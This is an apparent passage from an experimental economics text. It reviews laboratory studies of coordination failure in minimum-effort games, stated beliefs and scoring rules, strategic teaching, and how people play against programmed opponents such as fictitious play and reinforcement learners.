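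Crawford explains the effect of group size with a simpler game. Low effort pays 1 for certain, and high effort pays 2 if everyone in the group chooses it and 0 otherwise. If a large population meets in random pairs, high effort pays better as long as more than half the population chooses it, so a few low choices do no lasting harm. If the whole population plays as one group, a single low choice makes low effort the better action for everyone. One person's low choice can therefore end the high-effort equilibrium in a large group. The group can get back to it only if everyone switches to high effort at once.

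### Why the cost of effort matters

Changing the cost of effort, b, does not change the equilibria as long as b stays between zero and a. Goeree and Holt (2005), in *An experimental study of costly coordination*, tested whether it changes behaviour. Their subjects met in random pairs for ten rounds and chose any effort from 110 to 170. Each subject earned one cent per unit of the lower effort in the pair, minus c cents per unit of their own effort. The value of c was 1/4 in three sessions and 3/4 in three others.

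Efforts started near the middle of the range in both treatments and had clearly separated by the fifth round. In the last three rounds, they averaged 159 when effort was cheap and 126 when it was expensive. Theories in which players best respond to the previous round don't predict this difference either, because the best response to a known effort is to match it, whatever the cost.

When you don't know your partner's effort, raising your own by one unit costs you c cents for certain and gains you a cent only if your partner's effort is higher. Your best choice is therefore the effort that your partner will exceed with probability c. If your partner is equally likely to choose anything from 110 to 170, which is roughly how subjects began, that effort is 155 when c is 1/4 and 125 when c is 3/4. If both partners reason this way, their efforts move further up in the first case and further down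 in the second, but the changes get smaller as their choices bunch together.

Quantal response equilibrium, in which players choose with some randomness and expect others to do the same, combines this pull with a fixed amount of noise. Goeree and Holt estimated the noise from the final rounds, and the model then gave average efforts of 154 and 126. These are close to the observed averages, but the noise had been estimated from the same data. They then applied the same noise to new three-player games, which was a harder test. When the payoff depended on the lowest effort, the model predicted 129 for a cost of 0.5, and subjects finished close to that. For a cost of 0.1 it predicted 154, but everyone settled at the maximum of 170. When the payoff depended on the middle effort, the model predicted 150, 140 and 130 for costs of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.6. The observed averages were 157, about 137 and 113,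 so the model correctly predicted that effort would fall as cost rose but understated how much.

A related calculation combines the effects of cost and group size by subtracting everyone's effort costs from the group's lowest effort. When one player changes effort, this total changes by the same amount as that player's own payoff, so players who each try to earn more tend to push it up. If all n players choose effort e, the total is e(1 − nc), which rises with e when nc is below 1 and falls when nc is above 1. In the 1990 experiments, effort cost half as much as it could gain (c = 0.5), so nc was about 7 in the large groups. In pairs it was exactly 1, which fits the lack of any trend when partners kept changing. The calculation doesn't explain why fixed pairs did so well. Presumably a player with a permanent partner is willing to lose a few cents to encourage the partner to choose a higher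 effort.

Myung and Romero (2013) found that when extra effort cost little, players often exceeded the group minimum, so groups took longer to settle. Raising the cost lowered effort but sped up convergence, sometimes by enough to increase average earnings.

The noise model also cannot reproduce differences between groups with identical payoffs, because it is an equilibrium model with no memory of earlier rounds. Goeree and Holt's three high-cost sessions ended with average efforts of 131, 112 and 135. The session that ended at 112 had begun with unusually low efforts, which probably made its members more pessimistic.

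### Growing a large group

Many firms have far more than 16 people and still coordinate. Weber suggested that they can do so because they start small. To test this, Weber ran sessions in which two people played the game for five or six rounds and others then joined, nearly always one at a time, until there were twelve. Everyone knew the schedule in advance. In nine sessions newcomers had seen the minimum from every earlier round, and in three they had not. Five control groups started with all twelve members.

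The minimum fell to 1 in every control group. When the nine groups with informed newcomers first reached twelve members, the minimum was 7 in three groups, 1 in another three, and 5, 4 and 3 in the remaining three. The group with a minimum of 4 soon fell to 1. When newcomers had not seen the record, the minimum was already 1 in every group by the time it had eight members. In each of those sessions, at least six of the ten newcomers chose less than 7 in their first round.

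There were few sessions, and with each counted as one observation, the advantage of informed over uninformed growth is significant only at about the 7 per cent level in a one-sided test. But three groups of this size reached the top effort level without communication, and according to Weber, no earlier experiment had produced any.

Newcomers could lower the minimum even when they knew the group's history. Across all the growing groups, the minimum fell 34 times, and 24 of those falls came when somebody joined. In one session, members seem to have learned that the minimum dropped by one with each arrival, and some began to lower their effort in anticipation. Weber also describes a follow-up in which a subject acting as manager set the pace of growth. All four managers expanded too fast and saw the minimum fall. Two started again, grew their groups more slowly, and reached twelve members with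 minimums of 6 and 7.

### Temporary changes in cost

A large group that is already stuck can't easily start again with two people, but someone might be able to change its payoffs temporarily. Romero (2011), in *The Effect of Hysteresis on Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, studied this with 32 fixed groups of four. Hysteresis means that a system's state depends on how it got there. Subjects chose high or low effort for 60 rounds. In half of the groups, the cost of high effort gradually rose from just below 0 to just above 1 and then fell back. In the other half, it did the reverse. At the extremes, one action is better whatever the others do.

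Romero compared the groups when the cost was 0.5. At that cost, each player earned $3 if all four chose high effort, and a player who chose low effort earned 75 cents. A player who chose high effort lost $1.50 if anyone else did not.

| Path of the cost | All four chose high effort, first time at 0.5 | Second time at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Low, high, low | 85% of rounds | 56% |
| High, low, high | 13% | 69% |

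In the first column, the same game produced very different results depending on what came before it. The groups in the second row escaped a bad outcome after the cost fell temporarily, and mostly stayed out of it when the cost rose again. Experience alone can't explain both changes, because the two sets of groups moved in opposite directions over the same rounds. By the second visit, however, they were only 13 percentage points apart, so the starting point had lost most of its influence.

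Romero had used quantal response equilibrium to predict this pattern. If players respond sharply enough to payoffs, the model has three equilibria at intermediate costs but only one at very low or very high costs. Romero assumed that a group stays near its current equilibrium until a change in cost eliminates that equilibrium. Even when the cost had risen to 0.99, 66 per cent of subjects still chose high effort, which earned 6 cents if everyone did the same and lost $4.44 otherwise. Low effort guaranteed 2 cents.

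Brandts and Cooper had already found in 2006 that temporary bonuses raised effort and that some of the gain survived their removal. But a similar measure failed in the first experiment, where the large groups went straight back to the lowest effort level after their rounds of free effort. Those groups had four times as many members as Romero's and more effort levels to choose from, and the full cost of effort returned all at once. Nobody has yet separated the effects of these differences. Size alone might explain the failure. If each of 15 people has a 96 per cent chance of choosing 7, there is still a 46 per cent chance that at least one will choose a lower level.

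### History or membership

A group that does badly in the first round and never improves may be trapped by its history, or its members may be cautious people who would have chosen low effort anyway. *How Large Looms the Ghost of the Past?* (Al-Ubaydli, 2011) raised this alternative explanation for the results of a related 1991 experiment by Van Huyck and his co-authors. Payoffs in that experiment depended on the group's median effort, and groups of nine stayed at whatever median they started with.

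Al-Ubaydli used a simple majority game. A safe action paid $3, and a risky one paid $5 if most players chose it and $1 if not. Groups of seven played two rounds, then groups of three drawn from them played a third. When all seven were people, all six groups of three with a good record from the earlier rounds reached the better equilibrium, and all six with a bad record reached the worse one.

In the other treatment, four of the seven players were computers that all made the same randomly chosen choice in both rounds, so their choice was always the majority choice. The experimenter then removed them, leaving three people with a record they had not caused. All nine groups with a good record kept to the better equilibrium, but so did seven of the ten with a bad record. A good record therefore raised the success rate by 30 percentage points, compared with 100 points when people had made their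 own record. Subjects who chose the safe action in the first round were also more risk-averse in a separate set of choices between lotteries, which supports the idea that cautious people end up with bad records because of their own choices.

However, the 30-point figure may be too low for ordinary groups. When people have made a bad record, it is evidence that some of them are cautious, and a member who plays safe for that reason is responding to history. The design removes this part of the effect along with the bias, because a record made by computers gives no evidence of how cautious the other members are.

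The objection is weaker against the experiments on costs and growth, where the experimenter decided which history a group would have. In Romero's sessions, the same groups went from 13 to 69 per cent. Weber's sessions took place at different universities, which might have mattered, but the five growing groups at Carnegie Mellon University can be compared within one subject pool. Both groups with informed newcomers had a minimum of 7 when they reached twelve members, while the minimum fell to 1 in all three groups with uninformed newcomers.

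### Continuous time

Brief, low-cost attempts to cooperate help in a continuous-time prisoner's dilemma only because the partner sees them. In most minimum-effort experiments, players see only the group's lowest effort. If one player raises their effort while another stays at the lowest level, the first earns less and the others can't see the attempt.

Leng, Friesen and colleagues (2017), in *A minimum effort coordination game experiment in continuous time*, let subjects change their effort freely during 60-second periods. Groups coordinated no better than in discrete rounds. When subjects saw only the minimum effort, they rarely managed to raise their efforts together within a period. Showing them everyone's effort raised average effort in continuous time but not in discrete rounds. Minimum effort, which matters more for earnings, was also substantially higher, but the difference was not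 statistically significant.

*Perfect and imperfect real-time monitoring in a minimum-effort game* (Deck and Nikiforakis, 2012) found that almost all groups reached the best equilibrium when members could watch everyone's choices in real time. Monitoring did not help when members were arranged in a virtual circle and saw only their immediate neighbours' choices. These players couldn't tell whether someone further round the circle was lowering the group's minimum effort.

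This problem disappears with two players, because each has only one other person to watch. Zhao (2021), in *Essays on Bimatrix Games in the Laboratory*, had pairs play a game with the same choice between a safe action and a better but riskier one. Pairs were more likely to converge to the better equilibrium when they played in continuous time than when they played in rounds.

### How common is coordination failure?

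Colin Camerer wrote in a 2003 textbook that coordination failure is common. In *When and Why?*, Devetag and Ortmann (2006) reviewed the experiments and disagreed, concluding that it is probably uncommon, in everyday life as well as in experiments.

They do not dispute the original result, which several other laboratories reproduced with groups of 6 to 14, but they argue that many changes to the design prevent it. Besides smaller groups, cheaper effort and gradual growth, they list a larger reward for the best equilibrium and messages before play. In one experiment by Blume and Ortmann, even a costless message stating which action a player intended to take helped. In another experiment, Cachon and Camerer charged subjects a fee to take part, which eliminated the problem. A fee can work because it makes low effort a certain loss, so players who expect others to avoid certain losses can expect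 high effort from them.

Devetag and Ortmann argue that features such as conversation and observation also make experiments more like ordinary life, so failure should be rarer there. This is plausible for small teams that talk, but less convincing for large groups, since Weber cites two studies in which large groups had difficulty coordinating even with communication. Devetag and Ortmann concede that a survey of this kind can hardly settle how widespread failure is, partly because few of the experiments took their group sizes or payoffs from real settings. The laboratory evidence supports the narrower claim that groups almost always fail when they start large, cannot talk and see only the minimum.

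At least one remedy on the list, playing for longer, has also failed a later test. Berninghaus and Ehrhart reported in 1998 that groups of eight coordinated better in longer sessions. One of six groups reached the best equilibrium in 10 rounds, three of six in 30, and five of six in 90. Because they kept total earnings constant, the longer sessions also had lower stakes per round. Gärtner, Östling and Tebbe (2023), in *Do we all coordinate in the long run?*, varied length and stakes separately with 78 groups of four in Copenhagen. Three of 38 groups reached the best equilibrium in 10 rounds and four of 40 in 50 rounds, and stakes made no difference either.

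The later study was large enough that it would very probably have detected an effect of the size reported in 1998. It was not an exact replication, because Gärtner and colleagues deliberately set the cost of effort high, at two thirds of what it could gain, and their subjects could not revise a choice within a round. Longer play might still help where effort costs less. In Copenhagen, players who had chosen more than the minimum mostly lowered their effort to match it, however many rounds remained. Effort rose again when the experimenters formed new groups or announced extra rounds, but fell back within a few rounds.

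## What players say they expect and what they then do

A player who chooses low effort in a minimum-effort game may expect the others to do the same, or may expect high effort but be unwilling to rely on it. The choice is the same either way, so experimenters also ask players what they expect. They can then separately test the two conditions for Nash equilibrium, correct beliefs and best responses to those beliefs.

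Whether players predict poorly or fail to act on their predictions depends on the game. In repeated games that require unpredictable play, people mostly act on their beliefs about what others will do, but those beliefs are poor forecasts. In unfamiliar games played once, people often don't choose the best response to what they say they expect. Experienced players of repeated prisoner's dilemmas come fairly close to both predicting accurately and choosing the best response to their predictions.

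### Paying for honest answers

Experimenters usually pay for stated beliefs with a scoring rule, a formula that pays more the higher the probability a subject gave to what then happened. Nyarko and Schotter (2002), in *An Experimental Study of Belief Learning Using Elicited Beliefs*, used one for a game with two actions, Red and Green. If p is the probability that a subject gave to the action the opponent then took, the subject earned, in cents,

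10 − 10(1 − p)².

Suppose you think the opponent will play Red with probability 0.7. If you report 0.7, you earn 9.1 cents when the opponent plays Red and 5.1 cents otherwise, or 7.9 on average. If you report 1, you earn 10 cents or nothing, which averages 7. If you report 0.5, you earn 7.5 whatever the opponent plays. Reporting your true belief earns the most on average.

Experimenters pay only small amounts for predictions because, if predictions paid more than the game, a pair could settle into repeating the same actions to collect the prediction money.

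### Sixty rounds of stated beliefs

Nyarko and Schotter's game had the payoffs below, with Row's listed first.

| | Column: Green | Column: Red |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: Green** | 6, 2 | 3, 5 |
| **Row: Red** | 3, 5 | 5, 3 |

The payoffs in every cell add up to 8, so the players have nothing to gain by cooperating. In equilibrium both choose Green 40 per cent of the time. Fourteen fixed pairs of students played 60 rounds and stated a belief before each choice.

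Players' stated beliefs never settled, moving by an average of 28 percentage points from one round to the next. In fictitious play, where beliefs follow how often the opponent has chosen each action, one more observation after 30 rounds can move a belief by only about 3 points. When Nyarko and Schotter gave players a new partner every round, which makes the past average a more sensible forecast, beliefs still moved by 22 points.

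The students chose the best response to their stated belief in about 75 per cent of rounds. Only about 55 per cent of their choices were best responses to how often the opponent had played each action in the past, compared with the 50 per cent expected from random choice. Stated beliefs also predicted individual choices better than reinforcement learning or experience-weighted attraction (EWA) did. That comparison favours stated beliefs, because students wrote them down just before choosing, while the other models used only the history of play. Some students may also have chosen an action first and then stated a belief that justified it, as Nyarko and Schotter acknowledge.

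The students' stated beliefs were poor forecasts. They earned $4.26 per student on average, while reporting the opponent's past frequencies would have earned $4.43 and answering 50-50 every time would have earned $4.50. The scoring rule squares errors, so confident mistakes lose the most money. Under a rule without squaring, the stated beliefs would have earned more than the past frequencies. The earnings under that second rule imply that students gave an average probability of 54.5 per cent to the action the opponent then took. They could predict their opponents a little, but they were much too confident in their predictions.

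### How often people act on their beliefs

Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker (2004), in *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games*, found much less consistency. Their subjects played 14 games once each, with three actions per player, and failed to best respond to their own stated beliefs in almost half of them. Even with a statistical model that allowed for random errors, they rejected the hypothesis that subjects' choices were consistent with their stated beliefs. Subjects seemed to think more about the opponent's incentives when stating beliefs than when choosing an action. The inconsistency is a problem for level-k models, which attribute departures from equilibrium to mistaken beliefs about others and assume that people act on those beliefs.

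Wolff and Folli collected best-response rates in *Why Is Belief-Action Consistency so Low?* from these two experiments and from others by Danz, Fehr and Kübler, by Ivanov, by Manski and Neri, and by Rey-Biel. They also included *Convergence*, an experiment by Hyndman, Ozbay and colleagues (2012) on how pairs reach equilibrium. The table adds Wolff and Folli's own result and the rate that random choice would produce.

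| Study | Type of game | Best responses | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manski and Neri | Two actions | 89% | 50% |
| Nyarko and Schotter | Two actions, constant-sum | 75% | 50% |
| Ivanov | Two actions | 57% | 50% |
| Rey-Biel | Three actions, constant-sum | 69% | 33% |
| Ivanov | Three actions | 68% | 33% |
| Hyndman and colleagues | Three actions | 66% | 33% |
| Rey-Biel | Three actions, variable-sum | 65% | 33% |
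| Danz, Fehr and Kübler | Three actions, variable-sum | 63% | 33% |
| Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker | Three actions, beliefs stated first | 59% | 33% |
| Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker | Three actions | 52% | 33% |
| Wolff and Folli | Four actions | 68% | 25% |
| Hyndman and colleagues | Four actions | 56% | 25% |

The raw percentages exaggerate some of the differences. Nyarko and Schotter's 75 per cent and the 66 per cent for three-action games in *Convergence* are both about halfway between the rate expected from random choice and 100 per cent. The rate in those three-action games also rose with experience, from about 60 per cent in the first ten rounds to between 70 and 76 per cent in the next ten.

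Wolff and Folli also expected information to help. Each of their 55 participants chose among four boxes 24 times, and could win €7 by avoiding the box that a randomly drawn person had chosen in an earlier experiment. Before choosing, they saw between 0 and 360 of the earlier choices. They did not best-respond more often when they saw more of them.

Wolff and Folli then proposed that people hold a range of possible beliefs, and draw one from the range when they act and another when they answer a question. Data that contradict a first impression can widen the range, which would explain why more information did not help. They devised this explanation after seeing the first results, but two further experiments supported it. In one, they asked people for the same belief twice, seven seconds apart and with no new information, and the two answers often differed. If the explanation is right, some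 players who seem not to best respond are in fact best responding to a belief that the question did not measure.

### Effects of asking

Asking people about their beliefs may make them think more about their opponents. Rutström and Wilcox (2008), in *Stated Beliefs Versus Inferred Beliefs*, tested this with the matching-pennies game from the worked example, setting Row's prize X at 19. Fixed pairs played 36 rounds. One group stated no beliefs, another made unpaid predictions of their opponent's more likely action, and a third stated probabilities under a scoring rule.

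The scoring rule changed how often Row players chose Heads in the first twelve rounds, but the difference was no longer significant in the last twelve. Naming an action had no significant effect compared with stating no beliefs, and Column players' choices did not differ significantly between the groups.

Rutström and Wilcox fitted a learning model to Row players' choices and inferred their initial beliefs. Without questions, Row players behaved as if Column had an 89 per cent chance of opening with Heads, although this estimate is imprecise. With the scoring rule, they behaved as if the chance was 45 per cent. Column players actually opened with Heads 40 per cent of the time without questions and 35 per cent with the scoring rule, so the questions seem to have made Row players' initial beliefs more accurate. Rutström and Wilcox suggest that asking matters when a large prize tempts a player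 to choose one action but thinking about the opponent favours another. Nyarko and Schotter's game has no such prize, and asking had little effect on play there.

Stated beliefs also did not always predict behaviour best. For Row players, the correlation between beliefs and choices was 0.21 for stated beliefs and 0.29 for beliefs that the model inferred from the history of play. The difference is of borderline statistical significance, and the inferred beliefs had an advantage because the researchers had fitted them to the same choices. For Column players, the results resembled Nyarko and Schotter's. Even so, the experiment gives reason not to treat a stated belief as a direct reading of what someone expects. It may be closer to a guess about the reasons for one's own inclinations.

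### Noisy choices and noisy beliefs

Friedman and Ward had subjects state beliefs and choose actions several times for each value of X in their matching-pennies games without feedback. This let them test a looser version of each Nash condition. The best-response condition was that people choose an action more often as its expected payoff rises, and choose the better action more than half the time. The belief condition was that people's expectations move in the same direction as the opponent's behaviour from game to game, and are right on average.

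Choices and beliefs both moved in the right direction. The levels were wrong, and the error depended on the player's role.

Row players, who faced the unusual payoff, had fairly accurate beliefs that leaned slightly too far towards 50-50, but they did not always act on them. Suppose the unusual payoff is 80, the other payoffs are 20, and Row expects Column to play Heads 25 per cent of the time. Heads then earns 20 on average and Tails earns 15, but Heads earns nothing three times out of four. In every game, most Row players chose the action with the lower average payoff over some range of beliefs like this. Ordinary risk aversion should not cause this, because the payoffs were chances of winning a prize. Friedman and Ward attribute it to subjects valuing each extra chance less than the one before.

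Column players expected Row players to choose Heads overwhelmingly when the prize was large, but Row players stayed fairly close to an even split. That expectation would have been right in Goeree and Holt's one-shot games.

Friedman and Ward then calculated how people would have played if they had always best responded to their stated beliefs, and how they would have played with correct beliefs but noisy choices. Neither calculation matched the data. Noisy choices mattered more for Row players, and wrong beliefs mattered more for Column players. Quantal response equilibrium allows for noisy choices but assumes correct beliefs, so it leaves out much of what Column players got wrong.

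The researchers assigned roles at random, yet Row players also showed more strategic sophistication in a separate set of games that was the same for everyone. Facing the lopsided prize seems to have made them think harder about their opponents.

### Teaching a partner

A player who has the same partner every round has a reason not to play the best response to their current beliefs, because an action that loses money now may change what the partner does later. Economists call this strategic teaching. Researchers who test each round separately will count it as a mistake.

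Hyndman and colleagues had 32 fixed pairs play a three-action game for 20 rounds, then gave the players new partners for a second such game. Each game had one equilibrium in pure strategies, and no other outcome was better for both players. Seventeen pairs settled on the equilibrium in the game where players could also find it by eliminating dominated actions, and sixteen did in the other game.

In these pairs, the player who settled first typically began choosing the equilibrium action three or four rounds before it was the best response to that player's own stated beliefs. The partner's actions and beliefs changed at about the same time. Some of this difference could come from how the researchers selected the players who led, since whoever settled first had more time for beliefs to lag behind. But the pattern became stronger when the researchers excluded players who had chosen the equilibrium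 action from the first round.

Teaching a partner to play the equilibrium fails if the partner learns too slowly. In one pair, Row chose the equilibrium action ten times in a row, but Column never expected it with enough confidence to make the equilibrium reply the best response, and Row gave up. Column had tried the equilibrium reply in round 4 and would have earned 37 per cent more by sticking to it.

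Members of pairs that never settled best responded to their beliefs at least as often as members of successful pairs had before settling, but they changed those beliefs more slowly. In a fitted model of belief learning, an old observation kept about 85 per cent of its weight each round for players in unsuccessful pairs, compared with about 56 to 62 per cent for the partners who followed a teacher.

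When the experimenters changed partners every round, which gave subjects little reason to teach their partners, the share of equilibrium actions in the first ten rounds fell from 57 to 29 per cent in the game with dominated actions and from 46 to 15 per cent in the other game. Over 60 rounds with changing partners, the share still reached 93 per cent in the first game, apparently because subjects gradually eliminated the dominated actions, but it ended at 6 per cent in the second.

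One result fits the teaching explanation less well. Hyndman and colleagues measure teaching by how often players who depart from their best response choose the equilibrium action. In the game with dominated actions, this figure was 62 per cent in early rounds with fixed partners and 68 per cent with changing ones. Some of what looks like teaching must therefore have another cause.

Teachers do not always aim for the stage-game equilibrium. Hyndman and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment by Fehr, Kübler and Danz in which both players could do better than in the only equilibrium. The better outcome was one player's Stackelberg outcome, the result if that player committed first and the other best responded. Of 27 pairs, seven settled on the equilibrium and six on the better outcome. In all six, the player whose Stackelberg outcome it was deviated in the final round to earn more. In another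 set of games, with a good and a bad equilibrium, 53 per cent of pairs reached the good one when the gain from teaching was large and the cost low, compared with 27 per cent when the gain was small and the cost high.

### Beliefs in repeated prisoner's dilemmas

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a good forecast of a partner's next move has to account for what both players have done and how much of the game is left. Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel (2021), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, had 302 people play either eight-round games or games with a 7/8 chance of continuing after each round. From the fifth game on, subjects stated in every round how likely they thought their partner was to cooperate. The questions started late to avoid influencing how subjects approached the game.

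Experienced subjects' average estimate of the chance that their partner would cooperate was within about two percentage points of the actual cooperation rate. After seven rounds of mutual cooperation, subjects gave their partner less than a 60 per cent chance of cooperating in round 8 when the game had a known end, and more than a 95 per cent chance when it did not. The partner's past actions were the same in both cases, so subjects could not have based both forecasts on those actions alone.

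The remaining errors were small but systematic. In the eight-round games, subjects overestimated cooperation in round 7 by almost ten points. A player who expects the partner to cooperate a little longer has less reason to defect early, which helps explain why cooperation breaks down so slowly. In the games without a known end, subjects underestimated cooperation in the first round by eleven points.

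To test whether subjects responded optimally to their own beliefs, Aoyagi and colleagues estimated which of ten strategies each subject was using and what each group of subjects believed about their partners' strategies. In the eight-round games, 38 per cent of subjects used the best available strategy given their beliefs, and another 39 per cent used strategies that earned 86 to 90 per cent of the maximum. The clearest exception was the 12 per cent who always defected, even though they expected most partners to cooperate until near the end. In the games without a known end, 84 per cent used strategies that were close to the best. The 11 per cent who always cooperated could have earned more by always defecting, given their beliefs, but they may have cared about their partners' earnings.

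This test is lenient because coming within 10 or 15 per cent of the best payoff is much easier than making the best choice in every round. Hardly anyone managed to do that against the computer in Duffy and colleagues' experiment.

Players' beliefs are accurate on average, but they differ from one player to another. In the games without a known end, subjects who used Grim thought that 80 per cent of others did too, while those who used tit-for-tat thought that 28 per cent of others used Grim. Experience does little to resolve this disagreement, because two players who cooperate in every round cannot find out how the other would have responded to a defection. A group can therefore go on cooperating indefinitely while most members best respond to beliefs that contradict one another.

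## People against programmed opponents

When two people play each other, both are learning at the same time. If they never reach equilibrium, one of them may be learning badly, or may be responding sensibly to a partner who keeps changing. Experimenters can separate these possibilities by replacing one player with a computer program. They know the program's rule, so they can work out the best reply to it and compare that with the person's choices.

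### A program that plays the equilibrium mixture

The simplest program plays its equilibrium strategy in every round. Shachat, Swarthout and Wei (2011) used such a program in two games in *Man versus Nash*. In the first, which is zero-sum, Row wins 1 from Column if both choose Left, 2 if both choose Right, and nothing otherwise. In equilibrium, each player chooses Left two thirds of the time.

As in matching pennies, a player who faces the equilibrium mixture earns the same on average from either action, and so from any mixture or pattern of the two. In this game, a human gains an average of 2/3 per round as Row and loses 2/3 as Column. The only reason to play Left two thirds of the time is that an opponent could exploit any other share, and this program never exploits one.

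Sixty students took part, 30 in each game. They played each other for 23 rounds and then, without knowing it, played the program for the remaining 177. In the last hundred rounds of the zero-sum game, 20 of the 30 students chose Left significantly more or less often than equilibrium predicts, including 14 of the 15 Column players. Two Column players chose Right almost every time.

In the second game, each player has a safe action that always pays 1 and a gamble that pays 2 or nothing. In equilibrium both players gamble half the time and earn 1 on average, so the safe action pays just as well without the risk. Here 21 of 30 students departed significantly from equilibrium, 16 of them by gambling too rarely.

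The order of choices also differed from random play for 26 of the 60 students. Most of the 26 repeated the same action too often, whereas people who try to look random usually switch too often.

These departures didn't lower the students' average payoffs, so they weren't mistakes. But they show that people have little tendency to play a mixed equilibrium just because their opponent does. A person facing equilibrium play has no incentive to play the equilibrium too, so any pressure towards it has to come from opponents who exploit departures.

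### Fixed mixtures that people can beat

If the Column program in the zero-sum game plays Left 80 per cent of the time instead, Row earns 0.8 from Left and 0.4 from Right. People do learn to exploit departures from equilibrium like this one when they are large enough. *Learning about Learning in Games through Experimental Control of Strategic Interdependence* (Shachat and Swarthout, 2008) reviews several examples. In a 1962 experiment by Lieberman, the opponent switched from the equilibrium mixture to an even split after 100 rounds. Subjects chose the best response about 20 per cent of the time just after the change and about 70 per cent by the end. But equilibrium also favoured that action, so they may have been moving towards equilibrium. Fox's 1972 experiment avoided this problem because the best response was the action that equilibrium play uses least. Subjects still came to choose it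 about 75 per cent of the time.

In an earlier experiment, Shachat and Swarthout varied the program's mixture from subject to subject. When the mixture was more than 15 per cent away from equilibrium, people began to converge to the best response, and many eventually played only that. Apparently they either did not notice smaller biases or did not think them worth exploiting.

### Programs that learn

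Shachat and Swarthout (2008) fitted two learning rules, reinforcement learning and experience-weighted attraction (EWA), to the choices of human pairs. They then ran the fitted rules as programs against new subjects in the same two games. Again, subjects played each other for the first 23 rounds and did not know about the switch to programs.

The programs detected biases in play better than people did. When a subject favoured one action, the program's choices usually shifted towards the best response, and the relationship was roughly linear, whereas human pairs showed no such relationship. However, the shifts were too small to be profitable. When one subject played the safe action in every round, the program chose the best response only about 70 per cent of the time. The programs earned about as much as people had in the same role in four of six comparisons, and significantly less in the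 other two.

The problem is mainly how these rules turn what they have learned into choices. When two actions have paid about equally well, the program plays each about half the time, even if the equilibrium is to play one of them two thirds of the time. Suppose a human Row player chooses Left 55 per cent of the time in the zero-sum game, and the Column program responds by playing Left 60 per cent of the time instead of 50. Always playing Left would cut Column's average loss to 0.55. At 60 per cent it loses 0.69, slightly more than the 0.67 it would lose by playing the equilibrium mixture regardless of what Row does.

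Programs that respond more sharply are easier to exploit. In 1967, Messick had people play against fictitious play, a program that best responds to how often its opponent has chosen each action in the past. The subjects earned well above the equilibrium payoff, and even more when the program remembered only the last five rounds. Coricelli's subjects won O'Neill's card game more often against fictitious play than people do against one another. Fictitious play repeats an action until the opponent's past frequencies have shifted enough to change its best response, so people can predict its next action.

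### How to lead a program that best responds

In games where equilibrium does not require randomising, people can exploit a learning program by steering it. Dürsch, Kolb and colleagues (2008), in *Rage Against the Machines*, had 681 people, most of them online, run a firm for 40 rounds against a rival run by a program. In each round, both firms chose how many units to sell. A firm that sells q units while its rival sells r earns (108 − q − r)q, as long as their combined output is not too large. In equilibrium, each firm sells 36 units and earns 1,296.

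One of the programs played the best response to the subject's last quantity, apart from a little random noise. If the subject has just sold q units, the best response is (108 − q)/2. A subject who sells 54 every round therefore keeps the program at 27 and earns the Stackelberg leader's profit, (108 − 54 − 27) × 54 = 1,458.

A subject who leads like this has to give up some profit in every round to keep the program's quantity low. With the program at 27, the subject could earn 1,640 in the next round by cutting to 40 units. But the program would then raise its quantity to 34, and the same 40 units would earn only 1,360.

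The most successful subject against this program sold 55 units in all 40 rounds. Another subject found a cycle that does even better on average.

| Subject sells | Program sells, in response to the previous quantity | Subject earns |
|---|---|---|
| 108 | 33 | −108 |
| 70 | 0 | 2,660 |
| 54 | 19 | 1,890 |
| 42 | 27 | 1,638 |

Flooding the market loses the subject a little money but drives the program out for a round, and the subject then profits while the program returns. The cycle averages 1,520 per round, compared with 1,522 for the best possible cycle. The subject's comments on two of the games were "tried to trick him" and "tricked him".

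Most people did not lead the best-response program. By a strict definition (at least 50 units in at least 36 of the 40 rounds), 19 per cent of first-time players led it, as did 32 per cent of those who came back to play again. First-time players earned slightly less than the equilibrium profit on average, but much more than the program.

People also out-earned fictitious play, though they needed longer to lead it because it responds to the average of all their past quantities. They also out-earned a reinforcement rule and a trial-and-error rule, which keeps changing its quantity in the same direction as long as its profits rise. Nine of the ten highest earners faced the reinforcement rule, but their high earnings were mostly luck. In the best case, the program happened to settle at about 10 units.

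The exception was a program that copied the output of whichever firm had earned more in the previous round. Both firms sell at the same price, so as long as the price is above cost, the firm that sells more earns more. If a subject raises output to 54, the program copies it, and both firms then earn nothing. Even the best first-time player did not reach the equilibrium profit against this program, and the program earned more than its human opponents. It was hard to exploit because it responded to the gap between the two firms' profits and not to its own profit.

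Some of the subjects' aggression came from the incentives. Online players, who competed only for a place in a ranking, sold 48.7 units on average. Laboratory subjects who received a fixed €10 sold 47.7, and those whose pay depended on profit sold 42.3, which was still well above the equilibrium quantity.

### Programs that look for human patterns

A program that plays the best response to its opponent's last move can be manipulated. Spiliopoulos (2008), in *Humans versus computer algorithms in repeated mixed strategy games*, instead designed three programs to exploit common habits in human play, and had people play 100-round games against them. One habit was win-stay/lose-shift, repeating an action after a win and changing it after a loss. People used it much less against the program that exploited it. They also randomised better against programs that could recognise longer patterns. Poor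 randomising is therefore partly due to weak incentives, since people become less predictable when predictability reduces their payoffs more.

Duffy, Naddeo and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive load and mixed strategies*, tested whether people randomise badly because they have too much to keep in mind. In each round, 130 students had to remember either a one-digit or a six-digit number while playing hide and seek against a program. If the program chose a different action from the student, the student earned 1 point for playing Up or 2 for playing Down. If it chose the same action, the student earned nothing. A student who plays Down at random a third of the time earns an average of two thirds of a point per round against any program.

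Two of the programs were easy to exploit. One played each action half the time, so always choosing Down would have earned 1 point per round. The other repeated the sequence Up, Down, Down, and a student who noticed this could have earned 1.33 points per round. The other two programs played their equilibrium mixture half the time and were designed to exploit the student in the remaining rounds. One best responded to the student's last four choices. The other checked whether the student's recent choices fitted win-stay/lose-shift or its opposite, and best responded to the pattern it found.

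| Program | Average points, six-digit number | Average points, one-digit number |
|---|---|---|
| Even split | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Up, Down, Down | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Exploits win-stay/lose-shift | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Exploits the last four choices | 0.66 | 0.60 |

Students missed most of what they could have gained against the programs that were easy to exploit. Tossing a coin would have earned them 0.75 against the program that split its choices evenly. The programs that tried to exploit students also gained little, and against one of them students earned more than the guaranteed two thirds.

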